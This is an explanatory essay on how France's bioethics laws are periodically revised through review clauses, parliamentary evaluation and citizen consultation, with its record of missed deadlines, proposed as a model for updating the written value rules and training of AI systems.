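# Scheduled revision with citizen consultation: France's bioethics laws as a model for updating AI value rules

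## What is a review clause, and what are AI value rules?

France regulates some of the most disputed practices in medicine through its bioethics laws, which set a date by which Parliament must review them. The laws govern organ donation, medically assisted reproduction, genetics and research on human embryos, and they establish principles such as consent, anonymity and a ban on paying donors, according to *Bioethics laws* (2024), a short guide from the Agence de la biomédecine, the state agency that oversees these fields. Parliament passed the first of these laws in 1994 and revised them in 2004, 2011 and 2021.

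In the version of the bioethics law that the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of Parliament, adopted in June 2021, article 41 requires Parliament to re-examine the law within seven years of its promulgation. Within four years, OPECST, Parliament's office for assessing scientific and technological choices, must evaluate how the law has worked in practice. The law was promulgated on 2 August 2021, so the seven years end in August 2028.

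### Review clauses and their alternatives

Article 41 is a review clause, a provision that obliges a legislature or other body to re-examine a rule by a set date while the rule stays in force. Ordinary legislation lasts until a later law repeals it (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, 2022), and the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin has called the French clause a legal curiosity. It would be less unusual in Canada, where federal and provincial statutes fairly often require a later review.

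A sunset clause goes further, because the rule lapses on a set date unless the legislature renews it. English parliaments were using sunset clauses by 1500. Since 2003, Australia has set almost all of its delegated legislation to lapse after ten years. In Britain, the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* (2013) lets ministers who make regulations include an expiry date, a duty to review the regulations' effectiveness within a given period, or both.

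Suppose a parliament decides in 2020 that fertility clinics may store a woman's frozen eggs for ten years and must then destroy them. By 2027 freezing has improved and many people find the limit too short, but the government is busy and nobody introduces a bill. If the law contains no date, the limit stands. If it has a review clause set for 2027, the limit still stands and a clinic that keeps eggs for an eleventh year breaks the law, but Parliament has missed its own deadline and its critics can complain. If it has a sunset clause set for 2027, the limit expires and clinics may keep eggs for as long as they like, though nobody voted for that. If Parliament had instead left the number of years to the health minister, the minister's first figure would stand until the minister signed a new order, which could happen at any time without a vote.

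The effect of a lapse depends on the underlying rule. In the invented case, a restriction disappears. *Les lois françaises de bioéthique* (Thouvenin, 2019) describes a French case in which a permission was due to expire instead. The 2004 law kept a ban on embryo research but allowed exceptions for five years, ending in February 2011. If the exceptions had lapsed, laboratories could no longer have relied on them to avoid the ban. The law also had a general review clause, and in Thouvenin's account the embryo research regime influenced the whole re-examination.

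A legislature can change its laws without a review clause. The Conseil d'État, which advises the French government on legislation, made this argument against a fixed review date when it examined the 2004 law. It reasoned that the law's principles were meant to be permanent and that Parliament could legislate whenever a new question arose (Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Deux recommandations* reports the advice). The government agreed, at least for a time. It left the clause out of its bill for the 2011 law, explaining in a written answer on the Assemblée nationale's site that a periodic deadline suits science badly because science can accelerate suddenly. Parliament nevertheless included a review clause in the 2011 law, with the interval set at seven years instead of five. The clause added no new power, but it gave Parliament a reason to revisit the law on a schedule, even when no scandal or lawsuit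 had forced it to.

Delegation solves a different problem. Under article 27 of the 2021 law, ministers consult two health agencies and then set by order the list of diseases for which hospitals screen newborn babies. They can add a new test without a debate in Parliament. Delegation works for lists, doses and time limits, where most people agree on the aim. It would not have worked for the core of the bioethics laws, which covers practices that intrude on the body or on private life, because Thouvenin explains that the French Constitution requires a statute for such practices.

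Review clauses also differ in what they require. Molloy and colleagues distinguish monitoring clauses, which require data collection on how a law is carried out, from review clauses, which require an assessment of whether particular provisions work, and evaluation clauses, which require the whole act to be measured against its aims. The British statute of 2013 also allows a review of whether the aims themselves "remain appropriate". Under British regulations, the review must be finished and published by the deadline, according to the government's *Updated statutory post-implementation review guidance (web version)* (2023). Article 41 of the French law is looser, requiring a new examination within seven years without specifying whether Parliament must begin or finish by then. It also does not oblige Parliament to change anything.

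### Why set a date in advance?

One reason is that the facts change. In a 1998 opinion that Agrobiosciences quotes, the CCNE, France's national ethics committee for the life sciences and health, said that the science behind the 1994 law was by its nature constantly changing, and that somebody had to ask what the changes meant for the law. Parliament wrote the 1994 rules before the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, in 1996, and before researchers identified the first lines of human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Lawmakers who had thought about embryos mainly as future children now had to consider them as a possible source of treatments.

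Views change too, sometimes while the technique stays the same. Fertility clinics could have treated single women and female couples decades before 2021, when French law first let them. Thouvenin comments on that long argument that the difficulty had always been the technique's social acceptability, not its use. A panel of scientists can report on what stem cells now make possible, but it has no special authority on what the French are willing to accept, so a revision meant to follow public opinion needs some way to find out what that opinion is.

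Both reasons reflect an older worry that technology changes faster than legislatures, regulators and courts can respond, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. Some rules stay on the books after the thing they described has changed greatly, and some new things arrive with no rule at all. A fixed date is one proposed remedy. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argued for greater use of statutes that expire as a way of responding to newly recognised risks. Fernandes Da Silva Ranchordas (2015), in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, answered the usual objection that people need legal certainty by arguing that some temporary uncertainty may keep laws in step with society and so give more certainty in the long run.

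Other scholars doubt that the dates achieve much. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, denied that sunset provisions tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. In a foreword to the study by Molloy and colleagues, the political scientist Philip Norton warns that legislators who know a review is coming may pass a doubtful provision on trust, and that the review may then be perfunctory. Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues (2005), in *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses*, looked at nine countries and the European Union and found that such clauses had done little to cut the burden of regulation, partly because ministries and interest groups that want to keep a rule mobilise as its expiry date approaches. However, the study measured deregulation, which was never the purpose of the French clause, so its finding is better evidence of who takes part in a review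 than of whether a review can update a rule.

Jones and Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, conclude from American evidence that a sunset works best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is a real choice. If they are right, a review clause lacks much of a sunset's force, because nothing expires. But there is good reason to accept this when the rule protects people. If the requirement of consent to organ removal lapsed by accident, the harm would be far worse than the temporary loss of money when a tax break lapses. A legislature may therefore sensibly prefer an outdated protection to none.

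A scheduled review is also of little use if nobody has gathered new information for it. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, gave the name planned adaptation to arrangements that combine a prior commitment to re-evaluate an existing policy from scratch with a systematic effort to produce new factual information in time for the re-evaluation. They searched American federal regulation, mostly in health, safety and the environment, and found 32 reported initiatives for revising old rules, of which five qualified. In some of the others, agencies changed rules without learning anything about their effects, and in some they studied the effects carefully but left the rules unchanged. Six were announcements that an agency would review its rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any of these reviews had ever happened.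 The search was informal, so these figures don't show how often planned adaptation occurs, but the six unconfirmed cases are a reason to be cautious about promises to review.

The air quality system is the best developed of the five. In 1977 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits for six common pollutants every five years, with outside scientists checking the evidence before officials consider the policy. The agency has repeatedly missed this deadline, and several reviews began only after opponents sued and a court ordered them. Yet it completed reviews for all six pollutants and changed many of the limits, raising some and lowering others. For airborne particles, it also changed what the rule covered. Regulators began with visible smoke, moved to particles under 10 micrometres across when studies linked smaller particles to disease, and later moved to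 particles under 2.5 micrometres. Congress had paid for a ten-year research programme aimed at the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues see this as the main advantage of a known review date, because people have little reason to fund research that might overturn a decision everyone considers final.

They also found that the pressure for such systems came from outside the agencies. Officials had understandable objections, including that it seems unfair to enforce a rule that may soon be softened, and that reviewing old rules takes money from a small budget for writing new ones.

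The French arrangement resembles planned adaptation because it pairs a new examination with an evaluation by OPECST. It differs in that reviewers must learn what a society finds acceptable, which no instrument can measure the way an air monitor measures particles. Since 2011, French law has required a national public debate before any reform of this kind.

### Rules for AI systems

AI value rules are written rules on how an AI system should behave, whose wishes and interests it should weigh, and how it should be overseen. Companies write the rules on behaviour in documents known as model specifications. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, calls its own a constitution and uses it to instruct Claude never to deny being an AI to a person who sincerely asks. The rules on oversight come largely from legislatures. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024,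 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use.

Both examples involve a value judgement on which reasonable people could disagree. For instance, some users of companion chatbots might prefer a character that never breaks the illusion of being human. Such preferences may change as people get used to the technology, as opinion about assisted reproduction did.

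Doctors can obey a new bioethics law as soon as they have read it, but a language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, has to be trained to follow a new rule. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which the company sets by training. The written rule is not stored among them as text that someone could edit, so the company has to turn it into training material. Staff or another AI model write sample conversations in which the answers follow the rule, or they compare two answers and mark the one that fits it better. A training program then uses many such examples to adjust the parameters so that answers of the preferred kind become more likely. Anthropic published one version of this method in 2022 under the name constitutional AI. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers using written principles, a model then judged which of two answers fitted a principle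 better, and the company trained on the results.

When a company edits the document, therefore, the models already in use do not change. New behaviour requires new examples, more training, testing and a release, and some customers keep using the older model after that. Because a model learns tendencies from its examples, it may follow a new rule in situations that resemble them and depart from it in others. Companies can add an instruction more quickly through the system prompt, a text that the model receives before a conversation begins and that can be changed in minutes. Such an instruction works less reliably when it conflicts with the model's training, and it does not reach every product, because outside developers who build on a model often write their own system prompts.

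Revising AI value rules involves changing the text and then training models to follow it, and the training is slower. The facts behind the rules change quickly because the leading companies release new models several times a year, while article 41 gives the French Parliament seven years to review the bioethics law. The French record since 1994 offers evidence on whether a cycle built for medicine, with a fixed date, an evaluation and a public debate, could keep AI value rules current.

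## How does the French revision cycle work?

Two short provisions create the cycle. Article 41 of the 2021 bioethics law sets the dates, and article L. 1412-1-1 of the public health code requires a national consultation, known as the États généraux, before a reform.

Article 41 of the *Loi n° 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021* (Journal officiel, 2021) gave OPECST until 2 August 2025 to evaluate the law, and gives Parliament until 2 August 2028 to re-examine it.

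Article L. 1412-1-1, in an English translation on the lawyers' website French Business Law, requires a public debate before "any proposed reform" on the ethical and social questions that advances in biology, medicine and health raise. The CCNE organises the debate after consulting OPECST and the relevant standing committees of Parliament. OPECST and the committees must also advise on whether the government should seek help from the National Commission for Public Debate, which usually runs consultations on large infrastructure projects. After the debate, the CCNE presents a written report to OPECST. If nobody plans a reform, the CCNE must still hold États généraux at least once every five years, although the article does not specify when the five-year period starts. It must also lead public debates every year on one or more bioethical questions.

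The article makes no exception for urgent cases. Read literally, it would require a government that found a dangerous gap in the law to wait for a national consultation before proposing a fix, and the yearly debates would not count as one.

### Who does what

The CCNE has 45 unpaid members and a chair appointed by the President of the Republic, who also chooses five of the members from what the law calls the main philosophical and spiritual families. Ministers propose fifteen members for their competence and interest in ethics, while research and health bodies propose another fifteen. Six represent associations of patients, disabled people, families and defenders of individual rights. The other four are a deputy, a senator and one member from each of the two highest courts, the Conseil d'État and the Cour de cassation. The President, the speakers of both chambers, ministers and research institutions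 can all refer questions to the committee, according to French Business Law's *Article R1412-4*, and its own members can raise others. The CCNE answers with opinions and cannot authorise treatments or introduce bills.

OPECST consists of eighteen deputies and eighteen senators. They question scientists, but an OPECST evaluation is a legislature's judgement of its own law. Four of them spent more than a year evaluating the 2021 law. They held about forty hearings, visited a kidney transplant centre and a genetic sequencing centre, and travelled to Spain and Britain to see how those countries regulate the same practices. Their report has 400 pages and 80 recommendations, according to the minutes of the meeting that examined it, the Assemblée nationale's *Examen du rapport d'information sur l'évaluation de la loi bioéthique de 2021* (2026).

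Much of the evidence comes from the Agence de la biomédecine, which authorises research on embryos and monitors transplants, assisted reproduction and genetic testing. The 2011 law, as the Sénat adopted it that June, required the agency to publish a yearly report and send it to Parliament, the government and the CCNE. The report had to cover new techniques, the progress of embryo research, the use of prenatal diagnosis and any trafficking in organs, eggs or sperm. Parliament had to pass it to OPECST, and each chamber was supposed to debate it. The agency's director may also ask OPECST for a hearing when a new technique seems likely to raise a new ethical problem. Parliament can therefore learn of a problem in any year, but it has no duty to act. One weakness is that OPECST judges the rules partly on figures from the agency that applies them.

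Regional ethics forums train health workers, observe local practice and help run public debates. They work with university hospitals and report each year to the CCNE.

The Conseil d'État has no task under either provision. It must advise on every government bill before ministers adopt it, but the government may disregard the advice. It also adopted a study on the revision of the bioethics laws in April 2009, two years before the 2011 law, though it had no duty to do so. The government decides what goes into its bill and when to present it, and Parliament can amend or reject it.

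### What each step produces

The current cycle had produced four main documents by December 2026, and the law requires a response to only one of them.

| Step | Date in the current cycle | Document | Who must receive it | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen panel deliberates during the États généraux | First half of 2026 | Opinion with recommendations | The public | Nobody |
| OPECST evaluates the 2021 law | 25 June 2026 | Report with 80 recommendations | Article 41 names no recipient | Nobody |
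| CCNE reports on the États généraux | June 2026 | Synthesis | OPECST | OPECST, which must evaluate it |
| CCNE gives its own view | December 2026 | Opinion 153 | Article L. 1412-1-1 names no recipient | Nobody |
| Government proposes a reform | Still to come | Bill | Conseil d'État, then Parliament | Conseil d'État must advise; Parliament decides |
| Parliament re-examines the law | By 2 August 2028 | New law, if Parliament passes one | President of the Republic | The President promulgates it |

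The 2021 law also ordered some smaller studies. Article 42 gave the government two years to report on the national stock of eggs and sperm, and article 43 gave it one year to report on how hospitals follow the rules for talking to relatives about organ donation. These reports answer narrow factual questions well before anyone has to reconsider the whole law, which brings the French arrangement closer to the planned adaptation that McCray, Oye and Petersen described.

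The CCNE opened the États généraux on 21 January 2026. According to its *Dossier de presse* (2026), the programme combined several kinds of consultation for different groups. The CCNE heard scientists, associations and companies at national hearings, while the regional forums organised debates open to local residents. Anyone could send a written contribution through an online platform. The CCNE also set up a panel of thirty citizens, chosen by lot, jointly with the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, an assembly of employers, unions and associations that advises the government.

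The 2011 law requires panels of this kind. Their members must reflect the diversity of society, receive training before they deliberate, and publish an opinion with recommendations. The experts who train them must be independent and come from several disciplines and schools of thought. In 2026 the panel considered two questions, one on genetic testing in the general population and one on restraint in medicine, meaning how far doctors should continue treatment. The wider consultation covered many more subjects, including reproduction, organ donation and artificial intelligence in health care. The CCNE left out the end of life because citizens had already debated it and Parliament was considering a bill.

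OPECST adopted its evaluation almost eleven months after the deadline in article 41. This was in time for the CCNE's opinion, but the public debates were already over. If OPECST had met the deadline, its report would have been available more than five months before the États généraux opened. People who came to a debate on egg donation could have read Parliament's account of how the 2021 rules were working, including its figures on waiting times.

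### Why the CCNE reports first and advises later

The CCNE has two somewhat conflicting jobs. It has to report what other people think, including people it disagrees with, and tell Parliament what it thinks itself. If it did both in one document, a deputy could not easily tell whether a sentence in favour of wider genetic testing came from the public debates or from the committee. People might also hesitate to take part in a consultation if the organiser had already announced its own conclusions.

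The CCNE publishes a synthesis of the contributions and waits some months before giving its opinion. In 2026, separate groups with different lead authors drafted the synthesis and the opinion. Deputies questioned the CCNE's chair, Jean-François Delfraissy, on 24 June, the day before the synthesis was due. They asked whether transgender people should have access to assisted reproduction, and whether a woman should be able to carry a child conceived with her female partner's egg. According to the minutes, the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Jean-François Delfraissy* (2026), he declined to answer, saying that the committee had just finished listening and had not settled its position. He promised answers for November, and the CCNE published them in December as Opinion 153, which the CCNE's *États généraux de la bioéthique 2026* describes as a "compass" for the next law.

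Article L. 1412-1-1 requires only the report on the debate. The CCNE gives the later opinion under its general mission to advise, and keeps the two documents strictly separate as its own practice. This separation is limited because the same committee chooses the themes, conducts the hearings and writes both documents. Each hearing group in 2026 had nine CCNE members and two from the regional forums. Anyone who condenses thousands of remarks into a report also has to decide which ones matter, however neutral they try to be.

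OPECST, a parliamentary office, provides an outside check by evaluating the synthesis. *Rapport sur l'évaluation, prévue par l'article L. 1412-1-1* (2015), a notice from the Paris public hospitals (AP-HP), records that OPECST did this in 2015 for a debate on the end of life, assessing the conditions in which the debate had taken place. Under Article L. 1412-1-1, OPECST's task now includes bringing out the scientific facts that people need to understand the reform. That may correct a consultation that rested on a factual mistake, but it's less useful for checking whether the synthesis represented minority views fairly.

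### What the deadline does not do

If Parliament misses the August 2028 date, the 2021 law stays in force, like any law with a review clause. Article 41 places the duty to review on Parliament itself, sets no penalty for delay, and gives nobody the power to force a review. Opponents of the American air quality limits, by contrast, could sue over a late review.

The consultation isn't binding either. The CCNE said in its press kit that the États généraux were not a place for making decisions, and Delfraissy told the deputies that the committee was there to enlighten them, while they represented elective democracy. Even if every speaker at every debate had favoured a change, Parliament could have refused it without giving reasons.

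Parliament can change bioethics law without the consultation if its own members introduce the bill. It did so in 2013, when it changed the rules on embryo research without holding États généraux. Opponents challenged the law before the Conseil constitutionnel, the court that checks statutes against the Constitution. According to Bioy (2013), in *A la recherche de l'embryon…*, the court held that Article L. 1412-1-1, which contains the duty to consult, applied to government bills and had only the rank of an ordinary statute. The Constitution, by contrast, gives the prime minister and members of Parliament an equal right to introduce laws, and nothing in it had prevented the members from introducing their bill or Parliament from passing it.

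Bioy, a law professor, agrees that one parliamentary majority should not be able to bind the next, since a later law can undo an earlier one. But he finds the distinction between the two kinds of bill unconvincing, because a government can avoid the consultation by asking a friendly member to introduce its text, which the 2011 Parliament had not meant to allow. He asks whether the article still obliges the government to do anything. It seems to have created at least a political obligation, because the CCNE held États généraux in 2018, before the government introduced the next major bill.

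An urgent reform can also go through as a member's bill, so the lack of an emergency exception matters less in practice than it seems from the text. The drawback is that nothing limits this route to emergencies.

Time may be the more pressing difficulty for the current cycle. The government presented its last bioethics bill in July 2019. The Assemblée nationale adopted it that October, and the Sénat passed a different version in February 2020. Each chamber then voted on it again, a joint committee failed to agree on a text, and the Sénat rejected the bill on 24 June 2021. The Assemblée, which has the last word, adopted it five days later. The Conseil constitutionnel gave its decision on 29 July, and the President promulgated the law on 2 August.

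The last bill took just over two years to pass, partly because of the pandemic. If the next one takes as long, the government would have had to present it in the summer of 2026, before the CCNE published its opinion, for it to become law by August 2028. That date is about twenty months after Opinion 153, and a presidential election is due in the spring of 2027. Parliament could perhaps claim to have met the deadline by starting its examination in time, since article 41 does not require it to finish. The CCNE made no promise about what would follow its opinion, and its press kit included no political timetable beyond that point.

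### How Parliament built the procedure

The laws of 1994 and 2004 each required their own re-examination after five years. Public consultation had a much smaller role. A 2005 decree, reproduced in the AP-HP's *Comité consultatif national d'éthique*, required the CCNE to hold one public conference a year and to organise regional meetings with the ethics forums, but it did not make these events a condition of reform.

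The first États généraux took place in 2009, before any law required them. A timeline by the Académie de Versailles, a regional education authority, lists citizen juries in Rennes on reproduction, in Strasbourg on organ donation and in Marseille on stem cells. The Conseil d'État, the CCNE, the Agence de la biomédecine and OPECST also gave their views. The 2011 law made the États généraux mandatory. Bioy suggests that the parliamentary majority at the time liked them for their conservative effect, because participants had tended to distrust biotechnology and ask for firm rules. If he is right, the majority adopted the procedure partly for the answers it expected, and it is less surprising that a new majority bypassed it two years later.

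Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that one version of the 2011 bill kept the five-year interval, but Parliament later settled on seven years. The final text gave OPECST six years for its evaluation, which left Parliament at most one year between the two deadlines to study the findings and vote.

The 2021 law kept the seven-year interval but brought the evaluation forward to the fourth year, three years before the new examination. The 2011 law had called for an "overall" new examination. Article 41 of the 2021 law omits "overall", which may leave Parliament freer to concentrate on a few subjects. The 2021 law also introduced the yearly debates and widened the CCNE's remit to cover how advances in any field affect health. The CCNE used this wider remit in 2026 to consult on climate change.

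Delfraissy told deputies in June 2026 that he had changed his mind and now thought a bioethics law every seven years was suitable. He said that the hardest questions involve several subjects, and that the French model, though imperfect, gives Parliament the views of citizens, of experts and then of the CCNE before it has to decide.

In 2021 Parliament also cut CCNE members' terms from four years to three, which seems to have made the committee's work harder. Half the committee changes at a time, so a renewal now comes every eighteen months instead of every two years. Each renewal requires several official approvals and takes months, and OPECST found that the committee's work stalls while it waits. A seven-year cycle now includes four or five of these interruptions, up from three or four. Members may serve only two terms, so someone who joins just after one bioethics law will normally have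 left before the deadline for the next. OPECST has recommended a return to four-year terms.

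## Has France kept to its own timetable?

France has missed every deadline so far for revising its bioethics laws. The first revision came after ten years and the second after just under seven, though both were due within five. The third was due within seven years and came after just over ten.

| Law | Deadline for re-examination | Next government bill | Next bioethics law | Delay of the new law |
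|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July 1994 | 1999 | 20 June 2001 | 6 August 2004 | About 5 years |
| 6 August 2004 | August 2009 | October 2010 | 7 July 2011 | About 1 year 11 months |
| 7 July 2011 | July 2018 | July 2019 | 2 August 2021 | About 3 years |
| 2 August 2021 | 2 August 2028 | None by early December 2026 | | |

The length of the delay depends on which step is counted, because the clauses require only a re-examination by the deadline. If the delay is measured to the date the government tabled its bill, the overruns fall to about two years, fourteen months and one year. Even if the opening of parliamentary hearings is counted instead, the 2018 deadline was missed by about ten days, because the mission that prepared the revision opened its hearings on 19 July 2018, according to Thouvenin.

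### Why the revisions came late

The first revision had the longest delay. OPECST evaluated the law, as Parliament had asked, but AP-HP's *Présentation sommaire de la loi n° 2004-800 du 6 août 2004* (2005), a note by the Paris hospitals' legal department, describes the re-examination due by 1999 as never having happened. According to Thouvenin, the government feared another stormy debate about embryos and waited until June 2001 to table a bill. It had reason to worry, because the 1994 laws had taken eight years from the first official report to the final vote, largely because of quarrels over assisted reproduction. The Assemblée voted on the bill in January 2002, but the Sénat did not vote until January 2003, after elections in spring 2002 had replaced a left-wing government with a right-wing one.

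Ministers control the timing of their own bills and much of the parliamentary timetable. Since a 2008 constitutional reform, they have had priority in two of every four weeks of sittings. Before that, they had priority in nearly all of them. A member's bill covering transplants, reproduction, genetics and embryo research would need weeks of debate, which only the government can easily provide.

Preparation for the next revision started on time, in 2009, but the government did not table its bill until October 2010, shortly before the exceptions for embryo research were due to expire in February 2011. The new law came five months after that expiry and twenty-three months after the deadline in the review clause. The same statute set both dates. The sunset clause may have worked better than the review clause, but the smaller overrun is not evidence of this, because any law passed after both dates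 would have overrun the later one by less.

The 2011 law gave OPECST until July 2017 to evaluate it. Parliamentary elections a few weeks before that date had renewed the whole Assemblée, and with it the deputies who make up half of OPECST. OPECST reported in October 2018, about fifteen months late and three months after Parliament's own deadline. The CCNE had opened the États généraux in January 2018 and delivered its synthesis on 2 July, so the consultation took up almost all the remaining time. On 18 July the government's spokesman promised a bill by the end of the year and a debate in early 2019. In November he told the media that the most disputed measure, access to assisted reproduction for female couples, would come in 2019. The bill followed in July 2019.

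The pandemic then slowed the bill, though it doesn't account for the whole two years. The Assemblée finished its second reading at the start of August 2020, and the Sénat didn't finish its own until February 2021. The chambers also disagreed on the substance.

The current cycle has also started late. OPECST adopted its evaluation in June 2026, almost eleven months after the deadline. According to the Assemblée nationale's minutes, the deputy Gérard Leseul said at the time that he and his three colleagues had begun work more than a year earlier, which suggests they started not long before the evaluation was due. The snap election of 2024, which again renewed the Assemblée, may have contributed to the delay. In the published summary of *L’évaluation de l’application de la loi n° 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021*, Leseul, Berthet and colleagues (2026) expect their findings to become outdated quickly,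 and they recommend an update before the 2028 revision and a permanent OPECST committee to follow bioethics.

France has missed smaller deadlines too. The government's report on the national stock of eggs and sperm was due in August 2023. Nearly three years later, Leseul and colleagues were still recommending that Parliament demand the report.

The CCNE's record is better, though this depends on how one reads the five-year rule for États généraux. The 2026 edition opened less than five years after the 2021 law, but the 2018 edition came six and a half years after the 2011 law. In 2013, the CCNE's president, Jean-Claude Ameisen, wrote to an Assemblée nationale committee about États généraux he was considering on assisted reproduction, but the next ones were held in 2018. The CCNE could perhaps argue that its debate on the end of life, which OPECST evaluated in 2015, met the duty.

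### Changes made between revisions

Parliament has sometimes changed the law between scheduled revisions. The 2011 law made the ban on embryo research permanent, with exceptions, after one of the most bitterly argued debates of that revision, according to an Assemblée nationale report. Elections in 2012 brought the left to power, and the Sénat debated a bill by the senator Jacques Mézard that October and December. The government supported the bill, and the Assemblée passed it in July 2013. The new law replaced the ban with a system of regulated authorisation, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le Conseil constitutionnel valide le texte autorisant la recherche sur l’embryon*.

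The 2013 law also loosened the conditions for research. Previously, researchers had to show that a project might bring major medical progress and that they could not achieve the same result without embryos or embryonic stem cells. Under the 2013 law, basic research qualifies as well as applied research, provided that it has a medical purpose and that, on current knowledge, it requires these embryos or cells. The Agence de la biomédecine still authorises each project, the couple must consent in writing, and no one may transfer an embryo used in research to a womb.

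In a written question on the Assemblée nationale's site, a deputy asked why Parliament was passing such a bill without a real debate or a proper impact study when no scientific discovery required it. The question was fair, because Parliament had settled the matter only the year before the Sénat took up the bill, and the most obvious change since then was a new parliamentary majority.

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision 2013-674 DC* of 1 August 2013 rejected the opposition's complaint that no États généraux had been held, because the duty to consult has only the rank of an ordinary statute. The court found no constitutional or organic rule that barred the bill. To bind Parliament, the duty would have to be in an organic law, which ranks above ordinary statutes, or in the Constitution itself. The court did not have to decide whether a government bill could skip the consultation, but its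 reasoning suggests that such a law would also be upheld.

The court also rejected the opponents' substantive arguments that the new conditions were too vague and that the law offended human dignity. It found the conditions clear enough, noted that Parliament had wanted to encourage this research, and held that Parliament had attached effective safeguards to the authorisations.

Leseul counts 2013 among the four revisions of the bioethics laws, along with 2004, 2011 and 2021. By that count, the rules on embryo research changed faster than the timetable required, and the public had no formal part in one of the changes.

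The rules on organ donation changed more quietly. Since 1976 French law has presumed that everyone is a donor after death unless they refused while alive, but doctors had to ask relatives whether the dead person had objected. Deputies amended this rule through a general health law of January 2016, with effect from January 2017. Doctors now inform the relatives instead. A national register is the main place to record a refusal, though relatives can still report in writing an objection the person had expressed. Le Quotidien du Médecin cites this change as proof that the fixed revision schedule is partly theoretical, since politicians readily act sooner when they see a need.

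Parliament's quick change did not settle the matter. Fewer than 1% of French people have joined the register, relatives still report most refusals, and the refusal rate has risen for several years to more than 35%, according to OPECST's evaluation. In the 2021 revision, Parliament returned to the subject and ordered a report on hospitals' talks with relatives. A scheduled review can therefore be used to check a change that Parliament made since the previous review.

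The latest interim change concerns egg storage. The 2021 law let women store eggs for later use without a medical reason, but only at non-profit centres, except in départements with no public service. By the end of 2025, women had made more than 60,000 requests and about 18,000 had obtained the procedure. The average wait was a year, which matters because fertility falls with age. Leseul and colleagues therefore recommended in June 2026 that all private fertility centres be allowed to offer it.

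In November the government proposed an amendment to the 2027 social security budget bill instead of waiting for the next bioethics law, and the Sénat adopted the amendment. *Conservation des ovocytes par des centres privés à but lucratif* (Gènéthique, 2026), published by a bioethics advocacy outlet, reports that the amendment opens egg storage to "certain" for-profit establishments, which is narrower than OPECST's proposal. *Budget 2027 de la Sécurité sociale* (Jacquot, 2026) reports that the senators spent six days on the bill, which also covered pensions, taxes, labour costs and health spending.

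Health insurance pays for the procedure in full, which gives the amendment some connection with a budget. It needs that connection because the Conseil constitutionnel strikes provisions from social security budget laws if they have too little effect on the system's finances. The bill still had further stages to go through after the Sénat's vote. People had at least had a chance to speak about reproduction at the États généraux of 2026, but the government acted before the CCNE had published its opinion.

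In June 2026 Parliament was also examining a government bill that would let police investigators compare DNA from crime scenes with the databases of companies that sell genetic tests, as the FBI does in the United States. OPECST wanted Parliament to set the rules for this practice in the next bioethics revision.

### Rules that waited

Other problems have had to wait, sometimes with harmful results. Under the 2021 law, a centre must stop storing an embryo that a couple has given for research if no project has taken it within five years. Leseul and colleagues want centres to be able to choose whether to end or extend storage. They ask Parliament to change the rule before the 2028 revision, because the limit will have taken effect by then.

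The five years from the law's promulgation end in August 2026, so OPECST made this request with little more than a month left. If it had reported by its own deadline, Parliament would have had a year to pass a one-line correction. This seems to be the most concrete harm caused by the late evaluation, and a later law cannot repair it because a centre cannot recover embryos it has stopped storing.

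The other case concerns a test that counts an embryo's chromosomes before a doctor transfers it to the womb. Embryos with too many or too few chromosomes often fail to develop, so the test might raise the chance of pregnancy or reduce miscarriages. Parliament kept the ban on this screening in 2021, partly because no study had shown convincingly that it worked. French researchers had obtained permission for a clinical trial that could have supplied the evidence by testing whether transferring only embryos without chromosomal anomalies led to more births. OPECST dates the permission to 2020, while Claereboudt (2026), in *PMA : le Conseil d'État confirme l'illégalité d'un essai clinique*, says the national medicines agency gave it in 2021.

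A court stopped the trial in 2024, after opponents argued that the law did not authorise the technique. The Conseil d'État, here acting as France's highest administrative court, confirmed that the trial was illegal, as What's Up Doc's *PMA : le Conseil d’État confirme l’illégalité d'un essai clinique* (2026) also reports. The ruling came on 25 November 2026, more than five years after the law. Parliament had kept the ban because evidence was lacking, and the ban then prevented French researchers from collecting that evidence. OPECST found that good data were still missing and recommended allowing the screening for a limited period, only within clinical trials.

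The ruling can be defended on democratic grounds. Gènéthique's *Le Conseil d’Etat confirme l’illégalité d’un essai sur le DPI-A* (2026), an interview with a lawyer from the Fondation Jérôme Lejeune, argues in its title that research is not exempt from democracy. If an agency could authorise in a trial what Parliament had refused to allow, Parliament's refusal would mean little. But this argument is about who should decide, and Parliament could have permitted a trial itself in the 2021 law. Scheduled revision depends on new evidence arriving before the next review, so a ban based on missing evidence should leave some lawful way to gather it.

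In this case the wait may end early. Eight deputies tabled a bill to allow the screening on 13 October 2026, and the Assemblée passed it at first reading on 2 December, a week after the ruling, according to Claereboudt's report *PMA : les députés votent l'autorisation du diagnostic préimplantatoire des aneuploïdies* (2026). The bill would permit the test in certain cases and still has to go to the Sénat. In *Nouveau tri génétique in vitro* (2026), Gènéthique objects that the bill's sponsors base their claim of a medical consensus on old, small and contradicted studies. Gènéthique campaigns on the subject, but OPECST, which favours a trial, agrees that the evidence is inadequate. Deputies voted to allow the screening without results from the research that the law had blocked for years.

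OPECST recommends that Parliament legalise over-the-counter genetic tests, under supervision, but wait until the next bioethics revision to do so. The embryo limit is more urgent because it will cause an irreversible loss. Whether waiting would cause such a loss seems a sensible test of which questions can be left to the scheduled revision.

### What the date achieved

It is hard to know how French law would have developed without review clauses, but some neighbouring areas of law had none, including the end of life, which has separate statutes. Parliament passed major end-of-life laws in 2005 and 2016 and was considering another in 2026, or roughly one a decade. It has revised the bioethics laws three times in twenty-seven years, or once every nine years. On this comparison, the review clauses did little to make Parliament legislate more often. The comparison is limited, though, because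 highly publicised cases of dying patients pushed the end of life onto the agenda, and few questions in genetics or embryo research have an equivalent.

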